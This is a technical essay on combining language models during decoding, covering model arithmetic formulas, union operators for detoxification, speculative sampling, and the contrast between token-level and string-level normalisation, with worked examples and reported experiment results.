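$$P(x) = \frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad R(x) = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{F}\sum_i f_i(x)\log Q_i(x)\Big), \qquad Z = \sum_x R(x)$$

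The proof takes a few lines. Since the weights for each token add up to $F$, all the $\log P(x)$ terms collect into $F\log P(x)$, and the sum to be minimised becomes

$$F\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{R(x)} \;=\; F\,\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P\,\|\,R/Z\big) - \log Z\Big].$$

Nothing in $\log Z$ depends on $P$, and the divergence is zero only when $P = R/Z$.

The proof also shows why the conditions are there. If the weights added up to different numbers for different tokens, $F$ would not come out of the sum. Dekoninck and colleagues call this condition mild, because one can always adjust the first model's weight, token by token, until the totals match. (That does change how much the first model counts for each token.)

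Individual weights can be negative as long as their sum $F$ is above zero. If $F$ were negative, the program would have to maximise the divergence, and the solution would put all the probability on the token with the lowest $R$. If $F$ were zero, the solution would also put all the probability on one token. For the formula $M - M_{\text{toxic}}$, whose weights are equal and opposite, this would be the token with the highest ratio of $M$ to $M_{\text{toxic}}$.

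The inputs must also cover the same tokens and give each of them a probability above zero, because otherwise some logarithms are undefined. The *language model arithmetic* code library therefore lets a formula mix different models only if they share a tokeniser.

### Linear terms

In a linear formula, each model has the same weight for every token. The solution divides these weights by their sum, so $M_1 + M_2$ and $2M_1 + 2M_2$ both give each model a weight of one half.

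DExperts fits without any change. Its formula gives the base model a weight of 1, the expert $\lambda$ and the anti-expert $-\lambda$, so the total is 1 and the division does nothing. PREADD and classifier-free guidance need more care. Dekoninck and colleagues list both as $M + \lambda M_a$, where $M_a$ is the model with an extra instruction $a$. Dividing by the total gives

$$\log M + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,\big(\log M_a - \log M\big).$$

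With a positive $\lambda$, the fraction never reaches 1, so this formula always has a weaker effect than giving the model the instruction. To exaggerate an instruction, as classifier-free guidance is meant to, the formula must put a negative weight on the model without the instruction. One of the paper's sample formulas, $2M_{\text{formal}} - M$, does this and matches PREADD at strength 2.

### Classifier terms

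A classifier scores a text and doesn't give a distribution over next tokens, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Dekoninck and colleagues build a distribution $Q_C$ by taking the classifier's score $C$ for each possible continuation and rescaling the scores to sum to 1. In their notation, $\lambda C$ then stands for a weight of $\lambda$ on the divergence from $P$ to $Q_C$ and $-\lambda$ on the divergence from $P$ to the uniform distribution. The $\log P$ parts of the two divergences cancel. What remains, apart from a constant, is

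$$-\lambda\sum_x P(x)\log C(x),$$

so minimising it raises the average log-score of the next token. The two weights also cancel in the total $F$. With one language model, $M + C$ therefore adds the classifier's log-score to the model's log-probability and rescales, which is the rule FUDGE uses.

Running a classifier on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so FUDGE scores only the most likely tokens and drops the rest. Dekoninck and colleagues also score only the top $k$ (the examples in *language model arithmetic* use 50), but they keep the other tokens and give them the classifier's score for the text so far. This is a sensible guess, since a perfect classifier's score for the text so far is its average score one token later.

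A classifier can represent attributes that are hard to describe in a prompt. For example, to make GPT-2 XL's writing look more human, Dekoninck and colleagues subtracted a detector of AI-generated text from the model, with a weight of 4.

### Union and intersection

Adding log-probabilities makes it hard to introduce a token that one model gives a very low probability. If one model gives a token 0.001 and another gives it 0.6, an equal-weight formula scores it at about 0.02 before rescaling. The union operator scores it at 0.6 because, for each token, it gives a weight of 1 to whichever model assigns the higher probability and 0 to the other. The weights always add up to 1, so the theorem applies, and the solution is the larger of the two probabilities, rescaled. Swapping the weights gives the intersection operator, which uses the smaller probability.

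With the made-up figures for the physicist and author prompts from earlier, the operators give:

| Next token | Physicist prompt | Author prompt | Linear, equal weights | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newton | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Sagan | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Baldwin | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The union is more lenient than the plain mixture, which gave Sagan 0.30. The intersection is stricter than the product, which gave Sagan 0.43. Chan and colleagues place all four in one family of averages that runs from the minimum to the maximum.

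Dekoninck and colleagues illustrate the union by asking a Llama 2 chat model what a UFO is. When told in a single prompt that it was both an alien and a human, the model answered as an alien. The linear combination of an alien prompt and a human prompt produced an answer that sounded mostly human. The union produced one that greeted a "fellow human" and then mentioned the speaker's fellow beings from a numbered planet. These are single responses chosen as illustrations, so they show what the operator is for but not how reliably it works.

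### What the weights really do when one is negative

The union turns out to be most useful inside a subtraction. To see why, it helps to work through the division by the total.

In $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$, the weights add up to 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives $2.5\log M - 1.5\log M_{\text{toxic}}$, which is the same as

$$\log M - 1.5\,\big(\log M_{\text{toxic}} - \log M\big).$$

So the 0.6 in the formula corresponds to a strength of 1.5. This is PREADD at $\lambda = -1.5$, somewhat stronger than the $-1$ that Pei and colleagues used against toxicity.

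In $M - 0.96\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{toxic}}, M)$, the weights add up to 0.04 for every token. Where $M$ gives a token at least as much probability as $M_{\text{toxic}}$ does, the union is just $M$, and $(1 - 0.96)\log M$ divided by 0.04 is $\log M$ again. The token's score doesn't change, although rescaling may still alter its probability. Where $M_{\text{toxic}}$ gives the higher probability, the result is

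$$\log M - 24\,\big(\log M_{\text{toxic}} - \log M\big).$$

The strength is now 24. If a token is 10% more likely under the toxic prompt, the linear formula multiplies its score by $1.1^{-1.5}$, or about 0.87, while the union formula multiplies it by $1.1^{-24}$, or about 0.10.

Here is one step with invented probabilities, again for a text that begins "That argument is":

| Token | $M$ | $M_{\text{toxic}}$ | Toxic ÷ base | $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$ | $M - 0.96\,\mathrm{union}$ |
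|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| stupid | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| unclear | 0.58 | 0.465 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| purple | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 |

The linear formula again boosts the nonsensical token "purple". The toxic prompt makes this token even less likely, so subtracting the toxic model multiplies its score by 8. The union formula leaves the score unchanged, and the token's probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.03 because other tokens lose probability. Dekoninck and colleagues designed the union formula this way because subtracting a whole distribution affects every token, including the many that have nothing to do with toxicity.

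The union formula also penalises tokens that are only slightly more likely under the toxic prompt, which is not obvious from its notation. "Wrong" is barely more common under that prompt, yet its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.05. At a weight of 0.99, which Dekoninck and colleagues also tested, the strength is 99, and a token that is 10% likelier under the toxic prompt keeps less than a ten-thousandth of its score. The formula then nearly bans every token that the toxic prompt makes noticeably more likely.

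### The toxicity experiment

Dekoninck and colleagues drew 2,000 toxic messages from a collection of posts on 4chan's /pol/ forum and had three models write replies of about 32 tokens. $M_{\text{toxic}}$ was the same model with a prepended sentence describing the conversation as threatening, stereotyping and profane. They scored the replies for toxicity with Perspective API and measured their perplexity under the unsteered model $M$. Each cell below gives toxicity, then perplexity, and lower is better for both. Self-Debiasing is an earlier method that also compares a model's scores with and without a description of the unwanted text.

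| Formula | Llama 2 13B | Pythia 12B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ (no steering) | 0.288 / 13.5 | 0.264 / 22.9 | 0.269 / 19.8 |
| Self-Debiasing | 0.251 / 15.5 | 0.230 / 27.7 | 0.253 / 22.5 |
| FUDGE, $M + C$ | 0.234 / 14.7 | 0.212 / 24.4 | 0.241 / 20.6 |
| PREADD, $M - 0.6\,M_{\text{toxic}}$ | 0.208 / 12.7 | 0.183 / 32.4 | 0.190 / 23.1 |
| $M - 0.96\,\mathrm{union}$ | 0.201 / 11.1 | 0.170 / 22.9 | 0.193 / 19.7 |
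| $M - 0.99\,\mathrm{union}$ | 0.186 / 12.1 | 0.171 / 26.2 | 0.188 / 24.2 |
| $M - 0.96\,\mathrm{union} + 0.04\,C$ | 0.172 / 11.4 | 0.148 / 23.9 | 0.174 / 20.3 |
| $M - 0.99\,\mathrm{union} + 0.01\,C$ | 0.162 / 12.9 | 0.150 / 28.0 | 0.174 / 24.8 |

Dekoninck and colleagues write that the union operator significantly outperforms all the earlier methods. On toxicity, the union at 0.96 is only slightly better than PREADD on two models and slightly worse on the third. The gain is clearer in perplexity, which is lower on all three models, by almost a third on Pythia. This is consistent with the union formula, which doesn't boost stray tokens. But low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good, because perplexity under $M$ also falls when text is bland or repetitive. On Llama 2, the steered replies had lower perplexity than the model's own.

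GPT-4 compared replies on toxicity and relevance, with the order shuffled. On Llama 2, the union formula and PREADD nearly tied, winning 40% and 38% of comparisons. On the other two models, the union formula won 41% to about 33%. The remaining comparisons were draws.

Adding a classifier helped more. The 0.04 in front of $C$ is divided by the sum of the other weights, which is also 0.04, so the classifier has an effective weight of 1, as in FUDGE. The same is true of the 0.01 in the last row. These formulas therefore combine two strong methods, and they gave the lowest toxicity on every model. The comparison may favour them slightly, since the classifier was trained on a dataset by Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective.

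The subtraction depends on how well the model follows its toxic instruction. Dekoninck and colleagues repeated the test on four sizes of GPT-2, with weaker settings. FUDGE beat the union formula on the two smallest models, which they attribute to those models following the prompt less well. The combination with a classifier still performed best at all four sizes.

Results were similar on a second task, which follows Pei and colleagues. Each model was given the first 32 tokens of 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative film reviews and steered toward the opposite sentiment. Across three models and two directions, the union formula beat PREADD on measured sentiment in three of six cases and had lower perplexity in all six. GPT-4 also chose its output over PREADD's more often in all six, by 1 to 10 percentage points. Adding the classifier gave the best sentiment scores in all six cases.

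*Palette of Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) independently repeated the toxicity test with Llama 2 7B in place of the 13B version, using the union formula as a baseline for its own method. The union again had lower perplexity than PREADD on all three models, but its toxicity was lower only on Llama 2 (0.199 against 0.215) and marginally higher on the other two. Together, the two papers provide good evidence that the union formula keeps text closer to what the base model would write, but weak evidence that it removes more toxicity than a well-chosen linear subtraction.

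Yang and colleagues also object to linear formulas in general. A model instructed to sound like a child also tends to be informal, so adding it to a model instructed to be formal weakens the formality, and the formula doesn't account for this overlap. They tested this by hiding a slightly negative sentiment in the instruction against toxicity and combining it with an instruction for positive reviews. The average sentiment score was 0.533 for the linear combination and 0.556 for their method, whose weights vary with the models' probabilities. The union scored only 0.442. The conflict they describe is real, but a difference of 0.02 suggests that it had little effect in this test.

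### Control over several attributes

A formula is more useful if increasing one weight has a predictable effect. To test whether it does, Dekoninck and colleagues wrote two longer formulas for a Llama 2 chat model. The first combined a happy prompt, a prompt for simple language and a union that brought in sports. The second combined formality, simplicity and a classifier for educational content. The researchers changed one weight at a time, held the others at 1, and had the model respond to 1,000 instructions from a public dataset. They measured simplicity by average word length and the other attributes with classifiers.

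Every attribute increased smoothly with its weight, and every curve except the one for sports was nearly straight. Dekoninck and colleagues plotted the curves against relative strength, which is the attribute's weight divided by the total weight. This is the right scale because the theorem also divides by the total weight.

Sports behaved differently because of how they wrote its term:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{union}(M_{\text{helpful}}, M_{\text{sports}}) + (1-\lambda)\,M_{\text{helpful}}$$

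By the same algebra as before, this formula boosts a token in proportion to $\lambda$ if the sports prompt makes it likelier than the plain "helpful assistant" prompt does, and otherwise leaves it alone. It is the toxicity formula in reverse. Sports content barely rose until the relative strength passed 1, where the formula applies the full difference between the two prompts. Above 1, there was more sports content than the sports prompt produced alone.

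The text mostly stayed fluent. The highest perplexity in any setting was 6.2, compared with 4.8 for the worst of the five individual prompts. With the educational classifier at a weight of 12, however, the text occasionally contained words that don't exist, because the classifier doesn't measure fluency. The curve for this classifier is also the least informative, because the classifier was used both to steer the text and to measure the result.

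Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the intuitive meaning of their formulas carries over to whole sequences. The curves support this for average attributes. But the experiment didn't measure whether each string has the probability that the combined models would jointly give it, and text can become steadily happier as a weight rises even if the strings don't have those probabilities.

### Speculative sampling for formulas

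Every prompt or model in a formula needs its own run at each token, so a formula with four language-model terms takes about four times as long as a single model. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce this time with speculative sampling, a technique that others developed to speed up single large models. It works because a language model can score several tokens of existing text in one run but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

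In the original version of speculative sampling, a small model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them together. Let $P_1$ be the small model's next-token distribution and $P_2$ the large model's. The algorithm accepts a drafted token $x$ with probability $\min(1, P_2(x)/P_1(x))$. If it rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more likely under $P_2$ than under $P_1$, in proportion to $\max(P_2 - P_1, 0)$.

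Suppose the draft distribution gives "Yes" and "No" probabilities of 0.5 each, while the correct distribution gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The program always accepts a drafted "Yes". It accepts a drafted "No" with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and otherwise replaces it with "Yes". This replacement happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the final output is "Yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, which matches the correct distribution. The program keeps the draft 80% of the time. In general, the acceptance rate is 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities.

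For a formula, the draft comes from part of the formula itself. Take $M + 0.5\,M_{\text{formal}}$, where the program waits for four tokens before running the second term:

1. The model $M$ writes four tokens on its own.
2. The program runs $M_{\text{formal}}$ once over the text and gets its scores at all four positions.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the program compares the distribution from $M$ alone with the distribution from the whole formula, and accepts or replaces the token by the rule above.
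4. At the first replacement, it throws away the remaining drafted tokens and returns to step 1. If it accepts all four, the run of $M_{\text{formal}}$ also provides the scores it needs for one extra token.

With more terms, the program repeats the check for each, comparing the distribution without the term to the distribution with it. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that a token that has passed through all the checks follows the distribution of the complete formula. Each term can have its own waiting time, but one has to run at every token to produce the draft, and classifier terms must also run at every token.

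A longer wait means fewer runs of the delayed term but more wasted drafts. The authors estimate the best wait from ten sample responses. If two terms need the same compute per run and the program accepts 80% of drafted tokens, their compute formula gives 2 runs per token with no wait, about 1.64 with a wait of three tokens, and 1.69 with a wait of four.

The speed was measured on Llama 2 13B Chat. As an additional shortcut, a simple autocomplete model, which guesses each token from the previous one, drafted text for the chat model.

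| Formula | Model runs per token, without → with | Milliseconds per token, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| $M$ | 1.00 → 0.80 | 24.9 → 22.8 |
| $M + 0.5\,M_{\text{formal}}$ | 2.00 → 1.03 | 48.4 → 30.4 |
| $M$ with three added prompts: happy (weight 0.5), formal (0.2), sports (0.05) | 4.00 → 1.32 | 97.0 → 43.3 |
| $M$ with three added prompts: formal (weight 1), sports (0.4), angry (0.1) | 4.00 → 1.44 | 97.0 → 46.1 |

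For the last formula, the number of runs fell from 4.00 to 1.44, and the time fell by a little over half, to 46.1 milliseconds. The saving is substantial, but the time is still 85% more than the 24.9 milliseconds the chat model takes alone, so the paper's description of the overhead as marginal is generous.

The saving also depends on the formula. All the weights in these tests were positive and most were small, so the complete formula stayed close to $M$ and most drafts were accepted. When Dekoninck and colleagues raised the weight of a single added term from 0.1 to 1, the number of runs per token increased. A subtraction with an effective strength of 24 would probably reject many more drafts, at least on text where the toxic prompt affects the predictions, but the paper gives no speed figures for one.

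### What the theorem leaves open

Speculative sampling samples exactly from the token-level combination. It produces each token with the probability that the formula's next-token distribution assigns to it, so the finished strings have the same distribution as they would if the program ran every term at every step. If the token-level combination differs from the combination over whole strings, speculative sampling does not correct the difference.

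The theorem also takes the text so far as fixed and finds the best distribution for one more token. One candidate token may lead to text on which the models disagree much more sharply than they would after another, but the minimisation at the current step doesn't include those later divergences. Chan and colleagues credit the minimisation to Dekoninck and colleagues but apply it to complete strings, rescaling only once, whereas model arithmetic rescales at every step. Optimality at each step therefore doesn't determine which complete strings a formula makes likely relative to the probabilities its models give them.

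## The case for scoring whole strings

When someone asks for text that suits two prompts, they want the finished text to suit both. Supporters of string-level combination therefore argue for choosing the distribution over texts first and deriving the next-token rule from it. Model arithmetic instead chooses the next-token rule first, and the distribution over texts follows from that rule.

### What the step constants leave out

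Take a product ensemble of $K$ models, where $Z_t$ is the sum of the models' multiplied probabilities over the vocabulary. Over a whole text, including the end-of-string token, the chain rule turns the numerators into the models' probabilities for the complete string. The token-level probability $q$ and the string-level probability $\Phi$ are therefore

$$q(y) = \frac{\prod_k p_k(y)}{\prod_t Z_t}, \qquad \Phi(y) = \frac{\prod_k p_k(y)}{Z}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\Phi(y)}{q(y)} = \frac{\prod_t Z_t}{Z}.$$

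The methods differ only in their divisors, and the product of the $Z_t$ depends on the path a string takes.

With two models, $Z_t$ is the probability that they would pick the same next token if each drew one independently. Suppose both models write a text independently, and a program keeps the text only when the two match. The kept texts follow the string-level product, because the probability that both models write $y$ is $p_1(y)\,p_2(y)$. In token-level combination, the program instead compares the models' draws one token at a time. When they differ, both models redraw that token until they match, and then move on to the next. A text's probability therefore doesn't fall even if the models needed a hundred attempts to agree on one of its tokens.

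### A worked example

Suppose two models write texts of two tokens. For the first token, both assign probability 0.6 to *a* and 0.4 to *b*. After *a*, one model assigns 0.9 to *x* and 0.1 to *y*, and the other does the reverse. After *b*, both assign 0.9 to *x* and 0.1 to *y*.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product | Token-level | String-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.0324 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
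| ay | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.0324 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| bx | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.1296 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| by | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

The token-level method scores *a* at 0.6² = 0.36 and *b* at 0.4² = 0.16, which rescale to 69% and 31%. After *a*, both candidates score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. These scores add up to only 0.18 because the models disagree, but rescaling hides the disagreement by raising each score to 50%. After *b*, the scores add up to 0.82. String-level combination keeps these totals, so texts that begin with *a* have a combined score of 0.36 × 0.18 = 0.0648 out of 0.196, or 33%.

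The token-level method thus produces *ax* and *ay* more often than *bx*, although one of the models gives each of them a probability of only 0.06. For a user who wants text that is likely under both models, *bx* is clearly better.

The plain product exaggerates the gap somewhat because it sharpens the distribution as well as combining the models. Multiplying two identical models, for example, squares their shared distribution, as a temperature of 0.5 would. Raising each model's probabilities to the power of one half before multiplying removes this effect. $Z_t$ is then 1 where the models agree exactly and less than 1 elsewhere. With these exponents, texts that begin with *a* make up 60% of the token-level output and 47% of the string-level output. The gap shrinks from 36 percentage points to 13 but stays in the same direction.

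Small disagreements also compound over a long text. If $Z_t$ is 0.99 at every step, the constants multiply to about 0.61 over 50 tokens and 0.007 over 500. Compared with token-level combination, the string-level product therefore favors the 50-token text by a factor of about 90. This follows from the definition, because two models are less likely to agree on all of a long text, but some users who combine two prompts don't want shorter answers.

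Combining scores over whole strings also makes the result independent of how the tokeniser cuts the text, because it depends only on the probabilities of the texts. Suppose the vocabulary contained *ax*, *ay*, *bx* and *by* as single tokens. Each text would then take one step, and the token-level method would give exactly the string-level column. Its share for texts that begin with *a* would drop from 69% to 33%, even though each model's probabilities for the four texts would be unchanged.

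### The exact next-token rule

The string-level product also has an exact next-token rule. Let $h(y)$ be the total score of all completions of a partial text $y$:

$$h(y) = \sum_{z}\prod_k p_k(z \mid y), \qquad \Phi(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{\prod_k p_k(v \mid y_{<t})\;h(y_{<t},v)}{h(y_{<t})}$$

The sum runs over every way of finishing the text, and $h$ is 1 once the text has ended. For two models, $h$ is the probability that they would finish the text the same way. In the example, $h$ is 0.18 after *a* and 0.82 after *b*. Multiplying these by the first-token scores gives 0.36 × 0.18 = 0.065 and 0.16 × 0.82 = 0.131, which rescale to probabilities of 33% and 67%.

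This rule has the same form as FUDGE, with $h$ in place of the classifier. It needs a forecast of whether the models will keep agreeing. Token-level combination omits this forecast, which is equivalent to assuming $h$ is the same after every candidate token.

A single language model doesn't need such a forecast, because the probabilities of all its completions add up to 1. When models' probabilities are multiplied, the products add up to less than 1, and the total differs for each partial text. Computing that total is generally as intractable as computing the global constant $Z$, because it also requires summing over every possible completion. Multiplying the models' own prefix probabilities doesn't give the total. In the example, both models give the prefix *a* a probability of 0.6, so the product is 0.36, but the sum that the rule needs is 0.065.

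Although $h$ can't be computed in practice, $Z_t$ is available as soon as the program has scored step $t$. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) describes token-level sampling as greedy and uses the constants $Z_t$ as a form of "hindsight". They lower the weight of a partial text when it turns out to be hard to continue. Sequential Monte Carlo applies this correction to several partial texts at once.

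They show the greedy behaviour with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. After "The Fed says", a program that only forbids tokens that break the rule started words such as "mortg" and "infl", which it then could not finish well. Hard constraints like this are the special case of a product in which one model scores each text 1 or 0.

The string-level approach samples from the combined distribution, which is also different from searching for the highest-scoring string. Lew and colleagues ran a wide search for the most probable continuation of "The Fed says" and got "no", which has a log-probability of −11.74 under LLaMA-7B, or about 1 in 125,000. It is still more probable than any single long reply, because the model divides most of its probability among a vast number of those. Samples from the combined distribution would almost never include such a reply.

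### Averages are easier than products

When the combination is an average, it is simple to sample whole strings. To sample from $\sum_k w_k\,p_k(y)$, a program picks model $k$ with probability $w_k$ and uses it to generate the entire text. This gives an exact sample, and only one model has to run.

The same distribution also has a manageable next-token rule, because the prefix probability of an average is the average of the prefix probabilities. Writing $\pi_k$ for the prefix probability under model $k$, the rule averages the models' next-token distributions with the weights

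$$w_k(y_{<t}) = \frac{w_k\,\pi_k(y_{<t})}{\sum_j w_j\,\pi_j(y_{<t})}.$$

These weights shift toward the model that has better predicted the text so far. In the example, both weights start at 0.5. The models predict *a* equally well, so the weights stay equal after the first token. If the next token is *x*, the prefix has probability 0.54 under Model 1 and 0.06 under Model 2, so the weights become 0.9 and 0.1.

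Token-level averaging keeps the weights at 0.5. Suppose the texts had a third token, to which Model 1 gives a probability of 0.8 and Model 2 gives 0.2. The string-level average gives it 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the token-level average gives it 0.50. With fixed weights, a model that would rarely have begun a text this way keeps half the influence over how it continues, so the text can start in one model's style and end in the other's.

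According to Chan and colleagues, most earlier work on combining language models during generation averages their token probabilities. Sampling exactly from the average of their string probabilities takes little compute, but each text then comes from a single model. The models never contribute to the same answer, so on average the mixture can't be right more often than its best member. Anyone who wants models to improve on each other has to use products or similar combinations, which are hard to sample from exactly.

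### Prompt intersection on GPT-2

Lew and colleagues use the term *prompt intersection* for the search for text that is likely under several prompts. Chan and colleagues adapted one of the Lew group's examples for the GPT-2 experiment with the physicist and author prompts. That experiment measures the gap on a real model.

A beam search, which keeps the 20 best partial texts at each stage, collected 200 completions that ended in a period. It ranked partial texts by the token-level product. Chan and colleagues then gave every completion a local score, from the token-level product, and a global score, from the string-level product rescaled across the 200. (Rescaling over all strings instead would have changed every global score by the same factor.)

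Both scores were appropriately low for one-sided answers such as "James Baldwin.", which is likely for an author but unlikely for a physicist. The scores differed on generic answers such as "a great guy.", which the local score overrated relative to "Carl Sagan."

To check which score was closer to the intended meaning, Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-2 the joint prompt "My favorite physicist and author is" and computed the probability of each completion. The correlation with these probabilities was 0.958 for the global scores and 0.090 for the local scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero.

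This is the most vivid evidence for the string-level view, and the direction of the result is convincing. The size of the contrast is less convincing, and not only because the test used one small model and one pair of prompts. The search kept the completions that token-level scoring ranked highest, so their local scores probably cover a narrow range, which tends to weaken a correlation. The joint prompt and the global score are also both based on probabilities of finished strings, so a completion to which GPT-2 gives low probability after any prompt of this kind will score low on both, which strengthens their correlation.

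The experiment also used the plain product, which sharpens the distribution. Many words can follow "a", so even two identical prompts would seldom produce the same completion, whereas "Carl" is almost always followed by "Sagan". Part of the penalty on "a great guy." therefore comes from squaring rather than from disagreement between the physicist and author prompts. Exponents of one half would keep the order of the global scores but change the local scores, and would test the effect of disagreement alone more fairly.

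### A family of string-level averages

The product and the average belong to a larger family of combinations, the generalised means. Chan and colleagues define them over complete strings $x$, with weights $w_k$ that add up to one and a single parameter $\tau$:

$$\Phi(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\Big)^{1/\tau}$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ gives the average, and letting $\tau$ approach 0 gives the weighted product. The formula approaches the smallest of the models' probabilities as $\tau$ goes to minus infinity, and the largest as $\tau$ goes to plus infinity. If any model gives a string zero probability, the string gets zero probability when $\tau \le 0$, but keeps some when $\tau > 0$ as long as at least one other model gives it a nonzero probability.

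Each mean is the best compromise under some measure of distance. The measures are the α-divergences, a family that includes both directions of the Kullback-Leibler divergence as limits:

$$D_\alpha(\Phi \,\|\, p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\Big(1 - \sum_x \Phi(x)^{\alpha}\,p(x)^{1-\alpha}\Big)$$

Chan and colleagues minimise the weighted sum of these divergences, where the probabilities in $\Phi$ must sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero shows that $\Phi(x)^{\alpha-1}\sum_k w_k\,p_k(x)^{1-\alpha}$ is the same for every string. Solving for $\Phi(x)$ then gives the generalised mean with $\tau = 1-\alpha$.

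The last column below applies four of the means to the two-model example, with equal weights.

| Combination | What it minimises over strings | Texts that begin with *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | the largest ratio $\Phi(x)/p_k(x)$, over all strings and models | 23% |
| Product | the weighted total of $\mathrm{KL}(\Phi \,\Vert\, p_k)$ | 47% |
| Average | the weighted total of $\mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\Vert\, \Phi)$ | 60% |
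| Maximum | the largest ratio $p_k(x)/\Phi(x)$, over all strings and models | 73% |

The token-level versions of all four would start with *a* 60% of the time, because both models give that token a probability of 0.6 and every kind of average of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6. Choosing between consensus and coverage therefore makes no difference to the first token, whereas at the string level it changes the share of strings starting with *a* from 23% to 73%.

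Taking the minimum over whole strings also limits how much more likely a text can become than it was under either model, a guarantee that token-level combination loses. In the example, no text is more than 1.92 times as likely under the string-level minimum as under either model, and no other distribution achieves a lower limit. Taking the minimum at each step, as the intersection operator in model arithmetic does, gives *ax* a probability of 0.30, five times what Model 2 gives it.

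For the minimum and the maximum, the step constants are only part of the problem. If one model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9, both give the whole text 0.09, so the string-level minimum before rescaling is also 0.09. Multiplying the minimum at each step instead gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The step scores multiply to the correct score for the string only when the models are combined by a product.

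### Products of experts and label bias

Multiplying whole distributions predates current language models. Hinton (2001), in *Training Products of Experts By Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, gives the example of a string of words that has to satisfy several constraints. One distribution, called an expert, can cover tense agreement, and another can cover agreement between singular and plural forms. Each expert scores the complete string, and their product favors strings that satisfy all the constraints. Hinton also warns that sampling from such a product is hard.

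Local normalisation is also a known problem in sequence labelling, where a program assigns a label, such as a part of speech, to each word of a sentence. A locally normalised labeller distributes a total probability of 1 among the possible next labels, however badly all of them fit. If only one label can follow, it gets the full probability whatever the next word is. *The Label Bias Problem* (2019) notes that in the worst case the model completely ignores the current observation (here, the word). Similarly, in the step after *a* in the worked example, rescaling hides that neither continuation suits both models.

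*Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor, Alberti and colleagues, 2016) cites discussions of label bias going back to Léon Bottou's 1991 thesis. It also cites the 2001 paper by John Lafferty and colleagues that introduced conditional random fields, which rescale scores once over complete label sequences. It proves that global normalisation can represent more than local normalisation when the scores for a label use only the words read so far.

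The proof uses two sentences that share their first two words. The second word has two possible labels, and only the third word shows which is correct. A locally normalised model has to divide a probability of 1 between those labels before it reaches the third word, and no later step can raise either label's share. The probabilities it gives to the correct labellings of the two sentences therefore add up to at most 1. A globally normalised model can bring both probabilities close to 1, because a poor fit at the third word lowers the score of the whole sequence.

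Global normalisation made a large difference in practice. Andor and colleagues trained programs to find the grammatical structure of sentences without looking ahead. Even with a beam search, the locally normalised program attached 81.35% of words correctly, compared with 93.60% for the globally normalised one. When the task was to shorten sentences by deleting words, for one sentence the local model gave an empty result a probability of 0.16, higher than the 0.13 it gave a sensible shortened version. The global model gave the empty result a probability below 0.0001.

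These figures support the view that local rescaling can discard useful evidence, but they don't measure the loss from combining two language models. Much of the parsing gap arose because the programs couldn't see the rest of the sentence. When they could look ahead, the scores were 93.07% and 94.01%. *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization* (2019) explains that local and global models are equally expressive in principle if each decision can draw on the complete input. Andor and colleagues also trained their network for global scoring, whereas an ensemble usually combines existing models without retraining them.

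*Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) uses a small example with three training sentences to extend the complaint to models that generate text without input. But Cotterell and colleagues proved that every string distribution has an exact next-token form, so the more specific fault in an ensemble is that it uses $Z_t$ where the exact rule needs the totals over all completions.

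Global scores also depend on a good search. Raiman and Miller (2017), in *Globally Normalized Reader*, built a system that answers a question by choosing a sentence from a document, then the first and last words of the answer. In one example, the system at first preferred the wrong sentence and gave the right one a probability of 0.49, but the final answer taken from the right sentence had a probability of 0.64. Local normalisation doesn't allow this, because an answer can never be more probable than the sentence that contains it. When the system kept 32 candidates at each stage, the global version found the exact answer 68.4% of the time and the local version 66.3%. With only one candidate, the global version fell to 58.8% and the local version to 65.7%.

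## The case for measuring text in bytes or characters instead of tokens

The previous two cases treat tokens as the unit of measurement. But users type and read characters, which each tokeniser splits differently. Supporters of a third view argue that probabilities should refer to the text itself. They point to a problem that arises even with a single unsteered model.

### One string, many token sequences

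A string's canonical tokenisation is the token sequence that the tokeniser produces for it. Other sequences from the same vocabulary usually spell the same string. For example, GPT-2's tokeniser turns "thanks" into one token, but the tokens "tha", "n" and "ks" also spell it. Vieira and colleagues count 78 possible sequences for "Hello, world", and the number grows exponentially as text gets longer.

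Training text contains only canonical sequences. The softmax function never outputs a probability of exactly zero, however, so a model leaves a little probability on all the others. It can reach the same string by any of these routes, and the probability of the string is therefore a sum over token sequences $y$:

$$p(\text{string}) = \sum_{y \text{ spells the string}} p(y)$$

Developers usually score only the canonical token sequence when training and evaluating a model. These scores add up to less than 1 over all strings.

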